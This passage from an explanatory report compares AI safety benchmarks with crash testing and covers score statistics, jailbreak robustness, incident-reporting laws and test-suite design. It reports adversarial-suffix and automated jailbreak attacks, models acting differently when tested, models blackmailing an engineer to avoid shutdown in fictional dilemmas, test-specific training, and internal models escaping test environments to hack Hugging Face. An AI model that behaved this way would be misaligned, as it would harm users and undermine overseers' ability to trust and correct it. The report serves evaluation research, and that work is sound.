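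Later work used more models and examined single items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how difficult each item is and how well it separates strong test takers from weak ones. In a common version, the chance that a model passes an item is

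$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's level of the trait, *b* the item's difficulty and *a* how sharply the item separates models.

Under this formula, a saturated test needs far more items than a harder test to detect the same difference between two models. Suppose the models have levels of 0 and 1, and *a* is 1. On an item of difficulty 0.5, they pass 38 and 62 percent of the time. On a very easy item, with a difficulty of −4, they pass 98 and 99 percent of the time.

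In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Good results on several refusal tests are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, as the tests largely measure the same thing. The paper covers models from small open ones to the main proprietary families, so this overlap is probably not limited to one developer's models. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate the full score.

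This kind of analysis can show that tests are redundant, but not whether strict refusal in a test prevents harm outside it. Models can also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

### Changing the prompts

Researchers can check whether a good score depends on the exact form of the test by changing the prompts and testing the same models again. Kaiyom and colleagues did this with HarmBench, using an automated method to add a string of text that is meaningless to people but can get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Higher scores mean less harmful responses.

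| Model | HarmBench | HarmBench with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o | 0.829 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.640 | 0.483 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.451 | 0.314 |

Scores fell by an average of 26 percent on the altered prompts. The ranking changed less, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two columns, but some changes would matter to a buyer. For example, Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the ordinary prompts but much lower on the altered ones.

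The drop doesn't prove that developers had built their models for HarmBench, because the altered prompts are harder for any model. The comparison between the two sides of the RAV4 was more informative because both tests used the same barrier, speed and overlap. An equivalent AI test would use new prompts that are as difficult as the originals.

AILuminate's two prompt sets, one for practice and one for official testing, allow part of that comparison. Both come from the same pool, so a model that did much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones would probably have trained on the practice set. With 12,000 prompts in each set and violation rates around 1 percent, a gap of 0.25 percentage points would be too large to attribute to chance. Ghosh and colleagues say that MLCommons monitors for such overfitting, but their paper gives no scores for either set.

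Even equal scores on the two sets would not rule out test-specific design. A developer could train a model to handle AILuminate's 12 hazards and two types of user, and the model would do equally well on prompts it had seen and prompts it hadn't. Detecting this requires prompts that someone else wrote in a different way.

Ghosh and colleagues describe an exploratory study by the company PRISM Eval that suggests how much the wording can matter. An automated tool revised its attacks according to what worked, and their effectiveness rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Attacks that worked on one system often worked less well on others, which is some evidence that the systems don't all share the same weakness. In AILuminate's draft jailbreak test, nearly every system scored lower under attack than under normal use, and some dropped by a full grade or more, according to Stanford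 HAI. MLCommons identified the systems only by number, so buyers can't use those results.

Researchers can also score a model more strictly by requiring it to answer correctly every time across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

A lower score under this rule doesn't necessarily mean that the variants are harder. Suppose that a model has a 97 percent chance of being right on every try, regardless of the question. It would answer correctly five times in a row

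$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

or 86 percent of the time. To show that models depend on a particular wording, researchers have to compare consistency across variants with consistency when they simply repeat the same question. For safety, the lower figure may still be the more useful one. Someone who wants harmful instructions can ask repeatedly, and needs only one answer.

### Training on cases like the test

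The most direct way to study test-specific design is to train a model for a test and then examine it in other ways. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind at Anthropic. The company had earlier placed AI models from several developers in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some of the models took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

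Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to prevent this in older Claude models. When they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it behaved better on the test but not in separate audits. Someone who saw only the test scores would have thought that the model had become safer in general.

Other training improved the model's behavior even in situations unlike the training material. In one version, the model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehavior on the original test fell to about zero, although the training never placed the model itself in a dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

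These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose the training themselves. They show that a developer can raise a safety score without a matching improvement elsewhere, and that training that looks little like the test can improve the score. They don't show how often either happens in models on the market. All the models came from one company, which also ran the experiments, and the audits were tests rather than records of real use.

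### From scores to real harm

None of these studies compares suite scores with harm to real users the way Teoh and Monfort compared crash ratings with driver deaths. Yu and colleagues found that benchmark designers seldom check their measures against real-world outcomes. They name one exception, MEDFAIR, a benchmark that links measures of fairness to established measures of clinical performance. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*, which describes an early version of AILuminate, warns that a good result shows only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

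A study like Teoh and Monfort's would need data on how much people use each model and how often it harms someone. Incident records are a poor substitute. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near misses, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The rise may reflect wider use of AI, more press coverage, or less safe systems. Many incidents also have little to do with what chatbot suites measure. In one, criminals used fake videos of the actor Jin Dong to deceive his fans.

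An incident in July 2025 came closer to what the suites test. The chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. Hate is one of AILuminate's categories, so a test of the updated chatbot might have detected the change. But a single case can't show whether chatbots with lower grades cause more harm overall.

Without such a study, researchers can estimate exposure by combining failure rates with data on use. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such content is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate. Hateful content was also nearly three times as common, so the formula gives about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate. The formula doesn't include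 severity, so these rates don't show which category does more damage.

The number of attempts also matters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose test items are private, reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 5.7 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 12 would succeed at least once 51 percent of the time against the first model and 16 percent against the second. Real attempts are probably not independent, and a developer may block an account after repeated attempts.

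Yu and colleagues also estimated exposure for US teenagers who ask chatbots for mental health advice. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the required standard in 12.5 percent of responses. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that it had 59 percent of users and Claude Sonnet 5 had 3 percent. HLDI weighted crash ratings by vehicle registrations for a similar reason. The teenage estimates depend on assumptions about how often people use each chatbot, and Yu and colleagues caution that the estimates don't measure how many teenagers were harmed.

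## Arguments for and against applying the crash-test lesson to AI

Nobody has yet compared AI safety scores with harm to users on a large scale, so people who design AI suites must rely on evidence from older industries, including decades of evidence from crash tests. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that the comparison fails because engineers can use physics to generalize from one crash result to other crashes, and no such theory exists for AI models. The small overlap test undermines the claim about physics, but the claim that AI lacks a comparable theory is harder to answer.

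### The case for the precedent

A common suite gives every model the same prompts and scoring. Customers can compare models, and a developer with a bad score has a reason to improve. Crash tests had both effects, and better-rated cars were mostly safer on the road. But most cars still shared a weakness at the front corners, which researchers found in records of real crashes. The lesson for AI would be to build a common suite, expect models to share weaknesses it doesn't test for, and use records of real failures to revise it.

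The crash-test record shows that shared tests can leave a weakness in place, but it does not show that they create one. AI models could also share weaknesses that have nothing to do with testing, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Revising the tests would help in either case, just as the small overlap test led manufacturers to strengthen the front corners of their cars regardless of what had made them weak.

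AI developers have also faced less pressure to improve so far, since few publish results on the same safety suites. A developer can leave out results from a suite on which its model does badly, but a carmaker can't stop IIHS from crash-testing its cars. A common AI suite would need outside testers who publish results whether or not the developer likes them.

### Do crash results carry over?

Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h. Engineers expect it to withstand a crash at any lower speed because they know which variables determine the outcome, such as the car's speed and construction. At 80 km/h, the car has only 64 percent as much energy to absorb. With a deep learning model, nobody knows which variables determine the output, so a good benchmark score does not establish a limit on how often the model will fail in use. Stanovsky and colleagues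 conclude that regulators who approve models based on benchmarks will certify unsafe ones.

The example is right about speed, at least as far as the cabin's strength is concerned. If *R*(*v*, *g*) is the risk of injury at speed *v* in a crash of geometry *g* (the side, angle and share of the front struck), the argument is that

$$v' < v \;\Rightarrow\; R(v', g) \le R(v, g)$$

The inequality compares crashes with the same geometry, but the small overlap test kept the speed at 40 mph and changed the geometry and the barrier. Only two of 11 cars with good moderate overlap ratings did well. The Toyota RAV4's result on one side also did not carry over to the other. Even the claim about speed may not hold for injuries, since Viano argued that manufacturers had tuned restraints for 35 mph in a way that hurt people in slower crashes. His data were too imprecise to show whether this happened, but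 physics does not rule it out.

Crash results don't carry over as freely as the paper suggests. But once engineers looked at corner crashes, physics helped them explain why the cabin collapsed and work out which changes to the test might matter, such as the overlap, the angle and the roundness of the barrier's edge. Volvo's engineers were running such tests long before any rating required them. AI researchers have no comparable list of test conditions to vary.

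Stanovsky and colleagues tested how much small changes in wording affect whether models refuse harmful requests. They took 160 requests from AIRBench, a public suite of 5,694 harmful requests based on regulations and company policies, and wrote each in 20 ways that kept the meaning but varied the phrasing and formatting, such as capitalization. Eleven open models with up to 70 billion parameters gave 35,200 answers, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each was a refusal. The share of refusals varied by at least 5 percent between the best and worst wording for most models, and by as much as 20 percent for Mixtral 8x7B.

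Chance could explain some of that. Suppose a model refuses each request with a probability of 90 percent, whatever the wording. Its score on 160 requests then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{160}} \approx 2.4$$

percentage points, and the best and worst of 20 such scores would typically be about 9 points apart. A range of 5 points is therefore weak evidence by itself. But the researchers also compared wordings in pairs, and a median of 11 out of 45 pairs (24 percent) differed significantly, while chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The effect seems to be real, at least in these models. None of them was a leading proprietary model, and an inconsistent judge could have added to the variation.

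Random sampling gives AI suites one basis for generalizing. If a tester draws 12,000 prompts at random from a large pool and a model fails 1 percent of them, its failure rate for the whole pool is probably within 0.2 percentage points of that. IIHS can't put a margin like this on a rating based on one or two crashes. However, sampling doesn't support conclusions about prompts outside the pool, and real users didn't write the prompts in it. Engineers have some idea of which crashes resemble the test, but with an AI model, changing a prompt's capitalization may be enough to change the result.

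This objection is stronger against legal approval than against ratings. Approval implies that a product is safe enough to use, while a rating means only that one product did better than another under stated conditions. Researchers can also check whether a rating predicts harm without a full theory of why it would, as Teoh and Monfort did with driver deaths. But they used nine years of crash data, and few AI models stay in use that long.

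As an alternative to benchmarks, Stanovsky and colleagues propose sorting applications by risk. High-risk ones, such as medical diagnosis, would need human oversight and audits of the system's behavior in real use. Lower-risk ones would carry warnings. The audits would be a form of field data, so on this point critics and supporters of the crash-test precedent want much the same thing. Stanovsky and colleagues recognize that human oversight can fail because the expert may end up approving whatever the system suggests.

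### Where cars and AI models differ

| | Cars | AI models | Effect on the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per test | Each crash destroys a car | One more prompt costs very little | Makes it easier to test many variants |
| Secrecy | Manufacturers know the whole test | Testers can hold prompts back | Helps against training on the test, until the prompts leak |
| Speed of change | Years between redesigns | Often months between models | Brings quicker fixes, but field data go out of date |
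| Deliberate misuse | Rare in crashes | Common | Makes average scores less informative |
| Field data | Detailed national crash files | Scattered reports | Makes it harder to find what the test missed |

Lower cost is probably the biggest advantage AI testing has over crash testing. The wording experiment used 3,200 answers per model, and running as many crash tests would mean wrecking 3,200 cars of each kind. IIHS took five years to add a rating for the passenger side, whereas an AI tester could run several variants of every prompt from the start. The saving is smaller for long tasks in which a model uses tools, and someone still has to check that the automated judges are right.

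Secrecy is a less reliable advantage, because testing a proprietary model exposes the prompts to its developer.

Crash tests adapted slowly, and that pace would be a problem for AI because models change quickly. The first small overlap ratings came out six to 12 years after the crashes that prompted them. If a developer replaces its model every six months, six years is 12 generations, and a finding about the first may not apply to the last. But a developer can correct a model on its own servers for every user at once, while old cars stay on the road for decades.

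Misuse is the most serious difference, because a tree doesn't look for a car's weak corner. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 0.5 percent of ordinary harmful requests, but to 80 percent of those written in one unusual style, which makes up 0.1 percent of a suite. Its overall rate of unsafe answers is

$$0.999 \times 0.005 + 0.001 \times 0.8 \approx 0.0058$$

or 0.58 percent, hardly different from that of a model without the weakness. An attacker who knows the style succeeds four times out of five. If several developers have built to the same suite, the style may work on all their models. A suite therefore needs a separate score for the worst style of attack its testers can find, because an average hides it.

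Unlike a car's frame, a model can also recognize that it is being tested. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that participants listed this among their worries about benchmarks, along with saturation and gaming. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, new prompts won't help unless they also look like real use.

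Participants were not much happier with field data. Developers tend to publicize successes rather than failures, and incident records often lack a description of what the AI system did. It can also be hard to tell how much of the harm came from the AI rather than the person using it. Crash investigators have an easier task because they can measure the damage to the car.

### Incident reports as field data

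California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could improve the records by requiring developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the state. The table is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and a summary by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
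| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Anonymized summary for the governor and legislature | Yearly from January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same way. Harm from a catastrophe counts, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control over a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it.

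Most of the harms that chatbot suites test for would fall outside this definition. For example, if a chatbot gives one person dangerous advice about suicide, the developer has probably not lost control of it in the legal sense. Crash researchers found the small overlap pattern in individual crashes, far below the scale of a catastrophe.

Another gap became clear in late July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. None of these events triggered SB 53, California's AI safety law. The state said the hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* reported (Pho,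 2026). The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to have developers watch for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose confidential information. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A lawsuit may reveal more detail than an incident report would have, but it covers only one case.

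The laws also leave out many models. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a covered model.

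Even a complete set of reports would contain little detail about each incident. An SB 53 report has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Crash files contain far more, and Brumbelow and Zuby could match each case to the car's rating. To repeat their study with AI, a researcher would need the model's version, its scores on the test suite, the conversation or actions that led to the harm, and a consistent measure of severity. To calculate a rate of harm, the researcher would also need to know how much people use the model.

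Outside researchers won't see the incident reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit them in confidence, and SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The yearly summary will combine incidents and leave out names. Some secrecy makes sense, since attackers could learn from a detailed report how to repeat an incident. But IIHS, NHTSA and automaker-funded researchers could challenge one another's estimates because they all worked from the same crash files. Controlled access for approved researchers would preserve some of that benefit.

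Developers may also leave things out of their reports. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The rules may improve. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development. New York's new oversight office can already issue regulations that require more information after an incident. As they stand, the two laws might reveal a few severe failures, but they are unlikely to produce a steady supply of ordinary cases like those in which crash researchers found the small overlap problem.

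### Comparing public prompts with new ones

Testers can check whether a model has been fitted to a suite, without waiting for incidents, by writing new prompts that are as hard as the public ones and comparing the results. IIHS did something similar when it ran the small overlap test on the passenger side of cars it had already tested on the driver side.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1 percent of 1,000 public prompts and 4 percent of 1,000 new ones. These numbers are invented. The gap is 3 percentage points, and its 95 percent confidence interval is

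$$0.04 - 0.01 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1000} + \frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{1000}} \approx 0.030 \pm 0.014$$

or about 1.6 to 4.4 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. With only 100 prompts of each kind, the same percentages would give an interval of roughly −1.3 to 7.3 points, and the tester could conclude very little. To narrow the interval to half a point either way would take about 7,400 prompts of each kind.

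The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, which they often aren't. If the tester writes 50 new requests and words each one in 20 ways, a model that fails one wording is more likely to fail the other 19. With *m* wordings per request and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, the variance of the score rises by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If *ρ* is 0.2, the factor is 4.8 and the interval widens to about 0.3 to 5.7 points. A total of 1,000 wordings of 50 requests then gives about as much precision as 208 separate requests.

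Equal difficulty is harder to establish than statistical significance. One check is to run both sets on an older model trained before the public prompts came out. If that model gives unsafe answers to 3 percent of the public prompts and 5 percent of the new ones, the new prompts are probably harder, and only 1 point of the first model's gap is left to explain. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the interval around that 1 point runs from about −1.2 to 3.2, so the evidence of test-specific design would no longer be convincing.

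Mistakes by automated judges distort the gap much less than they distort ratios between scores. With the same invented error rates as in the AILuminate example, the gap shrinks only from 3 points to 2.8, so testers should report it in points.

### What each rule for revision would cost

The crash-test record suggests several rules for keeping an AI suite useful, and the evidence for them varies.

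The best-supported lesson is to study failures among products with top scores. Brumbelow and Zuby needed to study only 116 casualties to identify a crash type that no US rating covered. Their figure of 24 percent had a sampling error of about 8 points either way, but it was precise enough to show where to look. Collecting the cases would be difficult for AI. Developers would have to disclose failures they would rather keep private, and investigators would have to read users' conversations without making them public. Without better incident reports, a suite's managers could start with complaints and with failures that independent researchers publish.

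Unannounced variants are cheaper and need no cooperation beyond access to the model. Car testing also provides strong evidence for them. Mirrored tests exposed weak passenger sides within a few crashes, and a test of a second body style exposed a weakness in the Ford F-150. Anthropic's training experiments showed that a model can improve on a test without improving in separate audits. The main objection is fairness, since a developer may reasonably complain about a bad grade on a test it had no chance to see, especially if the new prompts are harder. IIHS handled this by publishing provisional passenger-side ratings before it made the test official, and AI testers could do the same.

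A test suite can serve two conflicting purposes by rotating secret prompts while keeping a fixed core. Fresh prompts make it harder to train on the test, and the fixed core makes it possible to compare this year's models with last year's. IIHS did something similar when it added a rear dummy to an otherwise unchanged crash. The core could be quite small, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate some benchmark scores from about ten items. But it would eventually leak, and its scores could then rise without any real improvement in the models.

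Rotation also requires writing many new prompts. If MLCommons retired all 12,000 official prompts after one round and ran four rounds a year, it would need 48,000 new ones annually. Replacing a quarter of them each time would take 12,000, but developers would already have seen most of the prompts in each round. There is little direct evidence so far that rotation works.

Version labels take almost no effort to add. Without them, people could confuse AI grades from different versions of a suite as easily as old and new IIHS grades, and within months rather than years. A useful label would give the suite version, the exact model, the date, and whether the developer's safety filters were on. Researchers would need this information to compare results, though many buyers would ignore it.

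A testing program can publish results before attaching incentives to them, as IIHS did when it waited a year before counting poor small overlap grades against its basic award. The drawback is that a product with a known weakness can hold an award in the meantime. An AI program could use a much shorter delay, perhaps a few months, because developers can retrain a model faster than Toyota can rebuild a car's front end. Some failures, such as giving working instructions for a biological weapon, are too dangerous for any delay. No AI award is yet known to raise sales as Top Safety Pick does, so at first the incentive might have to come from large customers who refuse to buy models with poor grades.

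### One suite or several

Several independent test-makers would be less likely than one to miss a weakness. If each independently has a 50 percent chance of overlooking it, the chance that three all do is 12.5 percent. If they copy one another's list of hazards, the chance stays near 50 percent however many there are. In crash testing, IIHS introduced the small overlap test while NHTSA had none, but both organizations gave the F-150 top marks until IIHS tested a weaker body style. AI suites may already overlap too much, as the existing refusal tests do.

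Having several suites also lets developers advertise whichever result suits them, and a buyer may learn less from five different scores than from one. A reasonable compromise is a common core of tests that every model takes, with each test-maker free to add its own. US car buyers already have something similar, because NHTSA and IIHS both run frontal tests but not the same ones.

Testers will find it harder to be independent in AI than in the car industry. IIHS can test a car without the manufacturer's permission, and insurers fund its work because they pay for crash injuries. AI testers often depend on developers for access. When the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).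 Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions, but readers can't check most of the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and expects them to report incidents. That access would let evaluators see failures that no public test suite can detect, but Anthropic would still decide whom to admit. Two new California laws could make testers less dependent on a company's permission. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. But neither law would help much if every registered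 auditor ran the same prompts.
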